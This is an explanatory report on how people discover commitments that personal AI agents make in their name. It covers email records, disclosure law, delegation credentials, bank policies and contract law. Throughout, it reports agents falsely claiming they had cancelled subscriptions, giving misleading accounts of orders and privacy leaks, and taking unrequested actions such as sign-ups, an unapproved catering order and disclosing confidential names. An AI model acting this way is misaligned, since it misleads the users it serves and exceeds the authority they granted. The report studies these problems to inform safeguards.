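Agents sometimes give users false reports of what they did. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, on simulated bookings and cancellations. For bookings, the instructions told the agent to report the name, the price and any extras. GLM-4.7-Flash failed to do so in 10% of bookings and Gemma-4-31B in none, which suggests that telling an agent exactly what to report helps. Cancellations went worse when the simulated website put obstacles in the way, such as a special offer for staying. In 184 of the 440 cases where the agent failed to cancel, it told the user it had succeeded. A user who had asked the agent to cancel an unwanted subscription would then believe it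 was cancelled until the next bill arrived.

A report can also be accurate about one act and misleading about another. In a test described in *SEAM* (2026), an AI agent placed an order and only then remarked on a safety warning in an email it had opened at the start. Its final message began "I've stopped short of confirming this to Sam". It had not replied to Sam, but the order was still in place. *AgentTell* (2026) found similarly misleading reports about privacy. In 4,663 test sessions, an AI agent's browsing gave away personal details, for example by opening a guide meant for subscribers to a particular plan. In 34.5% of those sessions, the final message assured the user that no such details had got out. The agents may not have recognised these indirect leaks as disclosures.

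Mittal and colleagues counted 679 passages in which Reddit users complained that an agent had misreported its own actions, more than they counted about agents that took on work outside the task. Another 204 concerned an agent that misdescribed its tools. One user's agent said "I can't email anyone" although it had a Gmail connection, and a user who believes that has no reason to check the sent folder.

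### The sent folder and the calendar

When an AI agent sends an email from the user's mailbox, the sent folder normally keeps a copy with the recipient, the time and the full text. An invitation the agent accepts appears in the user's calendar. The mail or calendar service makes these records, so they don't depend on how the agent describes its work.

Users have to check their sent folder or calendar to find these records, since neither alerts them. People have little reason to reread their sent mail, and they may not see an appointment three weeks away until that week arrives. An agent that writes from its own address leaves nothing in the user's sent folder. An agent with permission to tidy the mailbox can also archive or delete the sent copy.

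Forms and sign-ups on websites don't appear in the sent folder either. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an AI agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for services from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, that he had never requested. He wasn't sure what else it had changed. The husband of Solo.io's chief executive found out days after Claude repaired his computer that it had also changed other settings without telling him. Both anecdotes come from a company with an interest in the problem, since Solo.io gives them as its reason for building a tool that monitors AI agents on employees' laptops.

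In both cases the agent had done the job, and a user who checks only whether the job is done will miss anything extra. Developers of automatic checkers face the same problem. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that a list of criteria written before a task can't anticipate every unrequested cart item or enrolment, so the checker has to search the whole record of actions for them separately. Few users would do that after every task, even if their software kept a readable record.

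### Confirmations and bills

Shops, restaurants and airlines often send an automatic confirmation within minutes of an order or booking. It reaches users who weren't looking for it and includes the date, the price and sometimes the deadline for cancelling. But an ordinary email doesn't trigger a confirmation, so users don't learn about most promises and statements of fact this way.

A confirmation email can also fail to alert the user if the AI agent handles the inbox where it arrives. Because a confirmation needs no answer, the agent might archive it or reduce it to half a line in a daily summary. Olieslagers and colleagues mention that OpenClaw's standard email feature summarises new mail for its user. Someone who reads only the summaries relies on the agent that made a booking to mention it. The agent may leave it out without trying to hide it, because a confirmed booking seems to need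 no further action. A user can guard against this by having shops and banks send confirmations to a phone or to an address the agent can't access.

Fowler's card alert worked because it came from his card app and went straight to his phone. It was more reliable than Operator's own report, which understated the total by almost $12. A monthly statement is also independent of the agent but may arrive weeks later. Both show who took the money and how much, but usually not what the user agreed to. A free trial, for example, may not appear on a statement until it becomes a paid subscription, and a table booked without a deposit may not appear until the user is charged for failing to turn up.

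### The recipient, or someone else

A recipient's reply shows how they understood the message. If a plumber writes "See you Friday", the user learns that the agent contacted him and that he took the enquiry as a booking.

Users may take longer to find out about a clear, polite and welcome promise than about a clumsy one. A confused or annoyed recipient may write back immediately, but a satisfied one has no reason to write until the promise falls due. If the agent also answers incoming mail, as in the setup that Nylas describes, it may answer the reply too. The correspondence can then continue for several rounds before the user sees any of it, with each message adding to what the recipient expects.

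Sometimes users find out about a message only because the recipient tells them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2018 case from Portland in which Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, recorded a private conversation between a woman and her husband and sent it to one of his employees. The couple learned of this only when the employee told them. Alexa was much simpler than today's AI agents and had mistaken their conversation for a command, whereas a current agent might send a message as a step in a longer task. But a user whose agent emails the wrong person today could also depend entirely on the recipient to speak up.

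A third party, such as a colleague, a bank or the company that runs the AI agent, may also notice the message or commitment. Third parties tend to notice late, because they seldom look without a reason. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* discusses incidents in which AI models under evaluation affected outside organisations. Anthropic found its cases by reading transcripts after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. The affected organisations had not noticed anything, and at least some heard about it from Anthropic months after the earliest activity. These incidents did not involve messages in a user's name, but a company that runs personal agents may also hold detailed logs, and someone would have to read them to find such messages.

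### What the records of past incidents show

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took the Alexa case from one of two public collections of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then excluded cases that lacked a real agent, actual harm, or a failure in the agent's dealings with people, leaving 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

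They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also classed 453 incidents as low-autonomy, meaning the user took part in each step, and 242 as high-autonomy, meaning the agent worked on its own between contacts with the user. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed closely.

The researchers assigned 38 incidents to "limited visibility", one of two kinds of failure that concern discovery. In these incidents, the user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next. Half were low-autonomy cases, in which the user typically missed one action or setting, as in the Alexa case. In the 19 high-autonomy cases, the user couldn't follow a whole course of work, sometimes including instructions the agent had yet to carry out. A personal agent, for example, might have emails scheduled for next week that the user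 could still stop if they knew about them.

The larger category, "failure goes undetected", contains 152 incidents, 114 at low autonomy and 38 at high, in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. At low autonomy, the error was usually in a finished text that looked fine. For example, a Deloitte report for the Australian government contained invented references, which an academic outside the firm spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the agent could carry the error into its next steps. An agent that misreads a date in one email might accept an invitation, decline another because the two seem to clash, and book a train, leaving the user with three mistakes to find.

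Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in these counts because the counts depend on what journalists and others chose to report. The high-autonomy incidents also tend to be more recent, so some of the differences may come from comparing newer products with older ones. The high-autonomy group includes both users who approved a plan beforehand and users who saw only a summary afterwards, and these two kinds of users have very different chances of catching a commitment in time.

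The researchers argue that what users can see and undo depends heavily on how a company sets up its product. If Operator had only been able to report, the same model could have given Fowler a list of eggs, and he would have had no unexpected action to discover. The incidents described so far fit this argument, but the two collections don't record how many actions came between the user's last input and the harm, or whether anyone could reverse it, so the argument rests on reading individual cases.

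*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* covers reports of AI agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files. In the reports that showed when the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Users probably take longer to notice messages an agent sends in their name, because an email's effects begin in someone else's inbox, while a missing folder is on the user's own computer.

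Much longer delays appear in a public record that the security firm Manifold launched in October 2026. It counts 59 incidents since July 2025, and Vogel reports that the median incident took 70 days to come to light. Security controls, such as monitoring software, detected only 11 of them. The 70 days are not an estimate of how long a user takes to find an unwanted email, because the record covers many kinds of security incidents and an incident may become public long after the affected user learns of it. Manifold sells a platform for detecting and responding to threats from AI (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026), so it benefits if companies believe their existing controls miss threats.

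All such records miss the incidents that nobody has found. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 602 reports from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates into 487 records. They point out that even heavy overlap between sources can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, has the same limit because it counts a problem only if the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. Incidents that haven't been discovered yet can't be included in a median discovery lag, so the typical lag is probably longer than these records suggest.

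### Discovery lag against the time allowed to cancel

Finding out about a commitment helps most if the user can still cancel it. The user can undo the commitment if they discover it early enough to cancel before the penalty-free period ends.

Suppose an AI agent does three things for a photographer without her knowledge at 9 a.m. on a Monday. It promises a client the edited pictures by Friday, in an email that her mail service holds for 30 seconds before sending. It books a restaurant table for that evening, with free cancellation until 4 p.m. and a fee after that. It orders a lens from an online shop that accepts cancellations and returns for 14 days. These periods are made up for the example, and real ones vary between businesses.

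| Commitment | *W* | Found after one hour | Found after one day | Found after one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email promising the pictures by Friday | 30 seconds | Too late to stop, but an early correction may do no harm | The client may have made plans around Friday | She has missed the deadline |
| Restaurant table | 7 hours | She cancels free of charge | The evening has passed and she owes the fee | She still owes the fee or has already paid it |
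| Lens | 14 days | She cancels the order | She cancels or returns it | The return period has ended |

After an hour she can fully undo both the booking and the purchase, after a day only the purchase, and after a month neither. Once she finds out, the law can also require her to give prompt notice if she wants to reject an act done in her name.

The user is likely to discover the email last, although it is the act she has the least time to cancel. She would learn of the lens purchase from a card alert within minutes, or from the parcel within days. Before the evening of the booking, she could learn of the table only from the confirmation, and if her agent archives it, she may not find out until the restaurant charges her. The client who received the email is happy with the promise in it and has no reason to write before Friday.

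Some acts leave no time to cancel. Wang and colleagues mention an AI agent that was exploring a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place.

### What a sending delay would change

A sending delay holds an email for a fixed time before it leaves the mailbox. In the example, the delay gives the photographer her 30 seconds. It helps only if she learns about the email during that time, so a longer delay is useless if nothing alerts her to the waiting email.

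Suppose an agent holds each email for a fixed delay before sending it, and the user checks the list of held emails on her phone every two hours. If the agent writes an email at a random moment between checks, the chance that she sees it in time is the delay divided by 120 minutes. A 30-second delay gives her a 0.4% chance, ten minutes gives 8%, and an hour gives 50%. She sees every email in time only if the delay is at least two hours, and she would still have to read each one closely enough to spot a promise made in her name.

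A notification for each held email would make even a short delay useful, provided the user is near her phone. These notifications would interrupt her about as often as approval prompts, but if she didn't respond because she was asleep or in a meeting, the email would go out instead of waiting for her approval.

Long delays also cause problems. A client with an urgent question has to wait two hours for an answer, and someone else may take the free slot that the agent wanted to accept. A company could reserve long delays for emails that mention a price or a date, or that go to someone new, though its software would miss some commitments phrased in ordinary language. A delay in the mail service also doesn't apply to phone calls or to buttons the agent clicks on a website.

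Wajo's assistant Fo uses a different kind of hold, which keeps certain messages back until the user answers. Olieslagers and colleagues tested it with tasks designed to lead the assistant into actions the user hadn't agreed to. With the safeguards on, the assistant still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, including one to a landlord the user had only complained about, but the software stopped the message and the assistant asked the user first.

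The safeguards raised the share of these runs without a violation from 88% to 94%. Most of the gain came from keeping private details out of messages, where the share rose from 79% to 91%. For contacting people without permission, it rose only from 91% to 93%, because Fo's other instructions already prevented most of those emails. The safeguards added few interruptions, with user replies rising from 0.77 to 0.82 per run. In comparable tasks where acting was right, the assistant went ahead in 91% of runs, down from 93%.

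Wajo ran this test on its own product, with a simulated user who always answered. A real user may leave a held message unanswered for days, and the recipient then gets no reply. The hold also applied to only some kinds of action. When the user had handed over an email thread and someone on it proposed a meeting, Fo accepted for the user as readily with its safeguards on as with them off.

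## What the recipient can know about who is acting

When Wajo's assistant accepts a meeting on a thread its user has handed over, the person who proposed the meeting gets a yes and keeps the hour free. That person can't open the user's sent folder, read the agent's log or see which permissions the user has set. A recipient normally has only the message, or only the login if the recipient is a website.

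Recipients might want to know whether an AI agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. For example, a volunteer whom a Dot asks to come on Saturday might ask whether software wrote to her, which organiser it works for, and whether that organiser allowed it to fill shifts. Evidence that settles one of these questions often leaves the others open. Even answers to all three don't establish that the organiser knows about this particular request.

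### What a passing email check proves

When an email from maria@example.com arrives, the recipient's mail service usually runs three checks. SPF checks whether the delivering server is on a list, published by the owner of example.com, of servers that may send mail for the domain. For DKIM, the sending service signs a short fingerprint of the text and some of the header lines with a secret key. The receiving service fetches the matching public key from the domain's public records and can then detect any change to the signed parts. DMARC compares the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the domain in the "From" line that the recipient sees.

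An email that passes all three checks almost certainly came through a server that example.com had authorised. But the checks verify only the domain. The recipient has to rely on Maria's mail provider, which controls who can send from which address, to conclude that the email came from her account and not a colleague's.

None of the checks shows who wrote or approved the text. When an AI agent gives Gmail its access token and a message, Gmail signs and sends the message as it would if Maria had typed it herself. A promise she doesn't know about therefore passes every check, because authentication was designed to detect forged senders and the message comes from her own account.

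A recipient who opens the full headers may find a sign that a program handed the message to Gmail, but newsletter tools and customer databases leave similar signs. Some people add a personal signature with a standard such as S/MIME, which ties the message to a key that only they should hold. If the AI agent uses the mail software that stores this key, the agent's emails may carry the signature too.

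When an AI agent writes from its own address, as Vellum's assistant does, email authentication proves only that the message came from the assistant's domain. The recipient has to trust the assistant's claim that it works for Maria. If the agent writes from her mailbox instead, the recipient has good evidence of whose account it is but no evidence that an AI agent is involved.

### AI agents that identify themselves as AI

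The simplest way to tell recipients that an AI agent is writing is to have the agent say so in the message. Some agents already do this. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works on AI and consciousness, received an email from an AI agent that had read philosophy papers and related them to its own situation. After he posted about it, more AI agents wrote to him with follow-up questions.

Shevlin knew that he was dealing with an AI agent but not whose it was. According to Fast Company Middle East, the person behind it, Alexander Yue, took most of a month to come forward. Yue, a physics and computer science student at Stanford University, had written the agent in 306 lines of code. He had given it memory, web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what to do. The agent detected that its resources were running out, turned to philosophy and eventually emailed researchers.

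Shevlin would not have learned much about the agent's authority from knowing Yue's name. Yue had let the agent do whatever it chose, so the email was within its instructions, but he had not asked it to speak for him or to write to Shevlin. If the agent had proposed a joint research project, Shevlin couldn't have told whether any human was offering to take part.

A statement that the sender is an AI can also be false. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which includes messages from senders who said they were AIs. One described itself as an autonomous AI agent that had been reading sign-up forms, and linked to a published tool. Readers can use the tool to check the sender's findings, but a person could have written the description of the sender, perhaps as a joke or to avoid blame for what the message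 contains.

Much can stay hidden from a recipient even when the organisers are open about using AI, as an event in Manchester shows. A Semafor journalist received a pitch from Gaskell, an AI agent running on OpenClaw and an Anthropic model. Gaskell said it was an AI and described a technology networking event that seven AI agents were organising under three human overseers. The journalist replied with some tests. Gaskell supplied the first hundred digits of pi, but a human publicist could have copied these from a website. It also turned out to have offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters. It refused to name them, saying the list was confidential, but sent their names and some of their emails when the journalist asked for the raw logs of its actions.

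The logs also showed that another agent on the team had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and had lost its email access as a result. Semafor doesn't describe what the caterer was told or whether the order went ahead. If the agent had introduced itself as an AI working for the event, the caterer would have known what was placing the order and roughly for whom, but not that the overseers hadn't approved it. A caterer who asked the agent would have been relying on the same software that had placed the order. Only the overseers could have given a dependable answer, and the caterer would have needed a way to reach them without going through the agents.

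The student behind the project, Khubair Nazir, told Semafor that the agents can't tell public conversations from private ones, so a recipient who questions an AI agent about its authority may get too much information as well as too little. Gaskell gave away the names of reporters who had written to a publicist, and a competitor read some of what they wrote.

### How recipients judge AI-written messages

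Recipients who aren't told that an AI agent wrote a message are unlikely to work it out from the writing. In six experiments reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 people judged whether a human or an AI model had written short self-descriptions, like those on job, lodging and dating sites. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Many took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although AI models produce all of these. The participants were judging strangers, whereas someone who has exchanged emails with the user for years might notice a sudden change in style. But an agent that can read the user's old emails can also imitate them.

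Disclosure changes how recipients see the sender. *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (Cardon and Coman, 2025) surveyed 1,100 professionals about messages written with different amounts of AI help. 83% considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor had used little help, compared with 40% to 52% when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports a similar penalty from 13 experiments on people who used AI in their work, such as a professor who used it for grading. Participants trusted people who disclosed their AI use less than those who kept quiet about it, and trusted people whose use was exposed by someone else even less.

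This gives users a reason to leave disclosure off, but it also makes silence risky. A client who learns from a third party that an AI agent wrote the photographer's promise may conclude that she was hiding it, even though she had never seen the email.

Recipients may also blame the software for part of what goes wrong. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had people hold text conversations in which an AI system suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to their human partner. That partner chose which replies to send, so a user who didn't know about the message seems to have a better excuse. But the recipient may think that anyone who lets software write in their name should answer for it. These experiments don't show which reaction recipients would have, because they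 all concern people who knew they were using AI.

Professionals disagree about responsibility as well. The fraud-prevention company Darwinium asked fraud and risk leaders who is responsible when a transaction by an AI agent goes wrong, and 39% named the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank (Digital Transactions, 2026). These are opinions about a general question, and the respondents work for organisations that might have to pay if no one else is held responsible.

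### What disclosure law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains the broadest duty to disclose. Since August 2026, a company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty clearly covers a company's customer service chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers a personal AI agent's email to a plumber. The agent interacts directly with its user, who knows that it is software. If it also answers the plumber's questions over several emails, he has a good argument that it is interacting directly with him too. A single email that the agent sends from the user's mailbox is a harder case, because the provider can describe the product as a tool the user writes with.

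Any such duty falls on the provider, so Meta or OpenAI would have to build the disclosure in. The Act also places duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system, except those using it for a personal, non-professional activity. A private person whose AI agent writes to the landlord is therefore not a deployer, but a self-employed photographer whose agent writes to clients probably is. Even so, the photographer would have little to disclose under the deployers' rule on text, because it concerns text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

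Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. Amendments in 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market more time to comply. A mark in an email would help the plumber only if his mail program checked for it and showed him the result. Even then, he would learn only that an AI model generated the words, and not whether the user had requested, read and sent the email.

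California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must also be to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to bring about a commercial sale or influence a vote. As enacted, the law defines a bot as an automated online account in which substantially all the actions or posts are not the result of a person. Maria's mailbox hardly fits that definition, because she uses it every day and her agent uses it only occasionally.

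The requirement of intent excludes most unnoticed commitments in any case. Suppose Muse negotiates the sale of a user's car on a public marketplace and the buyer believes he is bargaining with the owner. The law might apply if the owner set this up to trick the buyer, but if the owner doesn't know about the negotiation, it is difficult to show that the owner intended to mislead anyone about it. A user who puts "my assistant is an AI" in the agent's standing instructions would do more for recipients than this law requires.

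Neither law requires the agent to identify its user or state the limits of its authority. Shevlin's correspondent had already given him the information that Article 50 is meant to provide.

### A credential that ties the AI agent to its user

A recipient could learn much more if the AI agent carried proof that a third party can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with existing sign-in technology. The recipient should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted the permissions the agent needs. The design extends OAuth, which users already use to connect their mailboxes, and OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one website with an account from another.

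If Maria's agent were to book a restaurant table this way, it would work as follows.

1. Maria signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues an ID token containing information about her.
2. She registers her AI agent with the provider, or the company that supplies the agent does so automatically when she creates it. The agent receives an agent-ID token with a unique identifier and, if the designers want, a description of its abilities and limitations.
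3. Maria signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, states what the agent may do, and includes an expiry date or a way to check whether she has withdrawn the permission.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the restaurant's booking system.
5. The booking system verifies the signatures, checks that the permission is still valid, and compares the requested booking with the stated scope. It accepts the booking only if everything matches.

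The access token in today's Gmail connections also records a permission, but only Gmail sees it, not the person who receives the email. In the design by South and colleagues, the restaurant would learn that Maria's agent may book tables for up to four people but may not spend anything in advance. It could then refuse a request for a table for twelve, even if the agent made the request because it misunderstood her.

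Such a check is only as good as the scope Maria writes. Software can reliably enforce a list of resources, such as one calendar the agent may read and another it may change. It has more trouble with tasks like "handle my social life", which don't translate into a list. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model turn plain instructions into formal rules for the user to review, but concede that users may miss errors in the translation. In Yan's experiment, people approved many actions they had earlier said they never wanted, so a quick review of a long list of rules seems like weak protection. South and colleagues also warn that frequent approval requests lead people to grant permission without reading.

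Recipients would also need software to check the tokens. A booking platform could add this to its system, but the plumber only reads his email on a phone. His mail service would have to check the tokens for him and show the result in a line he could understand, for instance that an AI agent sent the message and may propose appointments but not confirm them. The identity provider could also see which businesses Maria's agent deals with, which South and colleagues consider a serious privacy problem.

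A recipient who sees a credential proving that an AI agent is authorized to act for a user will probably depend less on apparent authority, the legal rule that can protect someone who reasonably relied on appearances. This benefit depends on wide adoption, because as long as most AI agents carry no credential, a restaurant that insists on one will turn away genuine customers.

### Signed mandates in payment systems

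Payment companies have a stronger reason than restaurants to demand proof, since they have to decide who pays when a customer denies an order. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the user is present, the agent assembles a basket, the shop confirms its contents and price, and the user signs a cart mandate for that exact purchase. If the user will be absent, they first sign an intent mandate that sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can then complete a purchase that meets them. The card network and the bank also receive a record showing that an AI agent is involved and whether the user was present.

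The type of mandate Geoffrey Fowler signed would have determined whether Operator had to ask him before buying eggs. With a cart mandate, Operator would have had to show him the $31.43 Instacart basket, and the shop would not have had a valid order without his signature. He had wanted only a price, so he would presumably have refused. If he had earlier signed an intent mandate for groceries up to $35, Operator could have bought the same eggs without contacting him. Every signature would have been valid, and he would still have learned of the purchase from his card app.

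A delegation token resembles the intent mandate, because the user signs it before the agent knows exactly what it will do. A payment mandate is easier to write, though, because a purchase has a price, a seller and a list of goods, and software can check each against a limit. A user can't set a numerical limit on what an agent may tell a client about when the pictures will be ready.

### A valid credential and an unaware user

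South and colleagues want the user's signature to show that the user knowingly granted the listed powers. But a user who knowingly grants a power may not know about each use of it. The consultant who told her agent in March to accept a client's meeting requests could have signed a delegation token granting that power. In September the client's system would validate the token and record her acceptance without her knowing about the meeting. The token would even make her position worse in one respect, because the client would have better evidence that she had authorised the agent. If the token had expired when the project ended, however, the client's system would have rejected the acceptance, and somebody would have had to ask her.

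The table compares what different kinds of evidence can establish for a recipient, assuming that nobody has stolen a key or password.

| Evidence | Is an AI agent acting? | For whom? | With what authority? | Does the user know of this act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated email from the user's mailbox | Unknown | The account holder | Unknown | Unknown |
| A line in which the sender identifies itself as an AI | Yes, if the line is true | Unknown, unless it names someone, and then unproved | Unknown | Unknown |
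| Correct username and password on a website | Unknown | The account holder | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delegation token | Yes | The person who signed it | Acts within the stated scope | Unknown |
| Intent mandate | Yes | The person who signed it | Purchases that meet the conditions | Unknown |
| Cart mandate | Yes | The person who signed it | This purchase | Yes, if they read what they signed |

Only the cart mandate gives the recipient good evidence that the user knew, because the user has to confirm the particular act. A restaurant could get similar evidence without a new protocol by texting the number Maria gave when she opened her account and holding the table until she answers. This works only if her AI agent can't read and answer her texts. It would also take up some of the time Maria hoped to save, so businesses would probably use it only for large orders and costly cancellations.

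South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could also include an address where the recipient reports what the agent did. These reports wouldn't depend on the agent's own summary. Reports sent to Maria's phone wouldn't prevent the agent from making a booking without her noticing, but they could let her find out within minutes.

### AI agents inside bank accounts

Banks faced these questions in the autumn of 2026, when customers began giving personal AI agents their logins. A bank that receives a transfer order is a recipient, like the plumber, but it stands to lose far more if it misjudges who is acting. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because of the risk to clients and to the bank. In *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026), a spokesperson says that JPMorgan refuses access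 when it detects a third-party agent using a customer's credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved providers.

Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab announced similar limits within the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still allow authorised connections to read balances. This resolves the problem of authority, because an agent that can only read can't commit the customer to a payment. Scalable Capital, a German bank, however, has let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok since August, but they have to approve each trade, and the models can't make payments or withdraw money.

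Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks were finding unauthorised AI agents inside customer accounts. "Unauthorised" mostly meant that the bank had not agreed. Customers had generally given their agents permission and login details, although most banks' rules require people to log in themselves. The next day Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that many cases would simply be customers handing over a username or password.

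Customers shared access willingly, which is a good reason to reject the suggestion that AI agents are breaking into banks. The bank also knows from this whom the agent is working for. But shared access doesn't establish what the customer asked the agent to do, and neither did Fowler's grocery logins. Sharing a bank password so that an agent can look for forgotten subscriptions does not mean agreeing to a transfer, but the password permits both.

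Mills reported that some agents appeared to exceed their instructions and that some contacted the banks' call centres. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, as EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes. Morgan Stanley, which had begun blocking outside agents, said it had not observed any rogue ones on its platforms. Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. Such a bank can notice an unusual transfer, but it would have to ask the customer whether the agent had exceeded its instructions.

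Many businesses have trouble with an even simpler distinction, telling good AI agent traffic from bad. In Darwinium's survey, 52% of banks could not do so, compared with about 40% on average across industries, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. Darwinium sells fraud detection tools and gains from such findings, but its results agree with what the bank executives told Mills.

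Meta is developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents. According to Sierra, the standard sets out how a customer's AI agent should make itself known to a business, obtain the customer's consent and then deal with that business, whether the task is a sweater order or a mortgage application. Poppy's aims are close to those of South and colleagues. To rely on Poppy, a bank would need to trust how Meta records a customer's permission and agree with Meta on who pays when the record is wrong. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is already working on liability rules with the developers of AI agents.

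Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), announced new terms on third-party AI tools from 24 November. Under these terms, an AI agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The bank therefore doesn't have to find out whether an AI agent sent an instruction or whether the customer knew about it. Payment law determines whether such a clause holds up in a dispute over a particular payment. A caterer or a plumber usually has no such agreement with the person in whose name an AI agent writes.

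## When an unnoticed commitment binds the user in law

Wells Fargo's terms specify in advance whether an AI agent's instruction counts as the user's own. Most recipients of an agent's messages have no such agreement with the user, so a court would have to apply contract law and agency law. Contract law goes by what people convey to each other, not what they privately intend, so an email that a reasonable reader would take as a yes can complete a contract even if the sender was only being polite. This is less certain when the sender never saw the email.

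Suppose Maria asks her AI agent to find out what it would cost to repair her garden fence. A builder offers to do the job for $2,400, starting on Monday. The agent replies from Maria's mailbox, over her name, that this is fine and he should go ahead. Maria knows nothing about it. The builder buys timber and turns down another job. The argument that she has a contract with him has four premises:

1. Maria put the AI agent to work and connected it to her mailbox.
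2. The law attributes what the agent does through her account to her.
3. The builder reasonably read the email as agreement.
4. Her not knowing about the email is no defence.

### A tool and the person who uses it

Maria's decision to use the software matters because US law treats the software as her tool. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model for state legislatures that every state except New York has enacted, according to the law firm Proskauer. UETA calls a program an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to start an action or answer messages without an individual reviewing them. Proskauer thinks that today's AI agents arguably fit this definition. In their official comment, the Commissioners describe such a program as a tool and reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible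 for the results, because the tool has no will of its own.

Maria could answer that she gave the agent a different job. The drafters' examples involve software that does only what it was set to do, such as a car maker's computer that orders parts within fixed limits. Whoever sets those limits has in effect chosen every order, but Maria only asked for a price. The drafters foresaw that programs might come to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether users should then be responsible for more or less of what their programs do.

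Maria could also point to the others who shaped what the agent did. *AI Agents are not ready* lists the company that trained the model, the developer who built the product around it and the suppliers of its tools, and argues that the user can't observe or change what controls the agent. Proskauer adds that a developer could program an agent to favour a particular seller over the user's interests. These are good reasons for Maria to complain to the company, but they are weaker against the builder, because he had no say in which software she used and she could have refused it permission to send messages.

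### Whose act the email is

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record such as an email is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The recipient can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The version in force in Massachusetts, the General Court's *Section 9*, has the same wording.

The rule is close to circular, because the builder needs to know when an act by software counts as Maria's. The Commissioners answer in their comment that a person's actions include those of the person's electronic agent. Their examples are three purchase orders sent in a buyer's name, one typed by the buyer, one by an employee with authority, and one issued by a computer programmed to reorder stock. None quite matches Maria's case, because the employee had authority and the computer kept within its settings, whereas Maria's agent went beyond its instruction.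 Courts may also depart from a comment more freely than from the enacted text.

Proof from a security procedure doesn't fill this gap, since it rules out a forger but not Maria's own AI agent.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also does not define when an agent's action is legally attributable to the user. Under the text on Justia, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left the question of attribution to existing common law, according to TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents for the web.

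Maryland has a more explicit rule for contracts about software and other computer information. As given in Pocket Law's *Determining attribution*, the rule counts a message as a person's own if that person or their electronic agent sent it, and whoever relies on the attribution has to prove it. If such a rule covered fence contracts, the builder would have to prove that the AI agent was Maria's, but the text doesn't seem to require proof that the agent had obeyed her.

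### What section 14 settles

Section 14 of UETA addresses Maria's claim that she knew nothing. Under it, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* repeats this. The Commissioners explain that a contract can form without human intent at the moment of contracting, because the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Their introduction to the Act adds that the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine".

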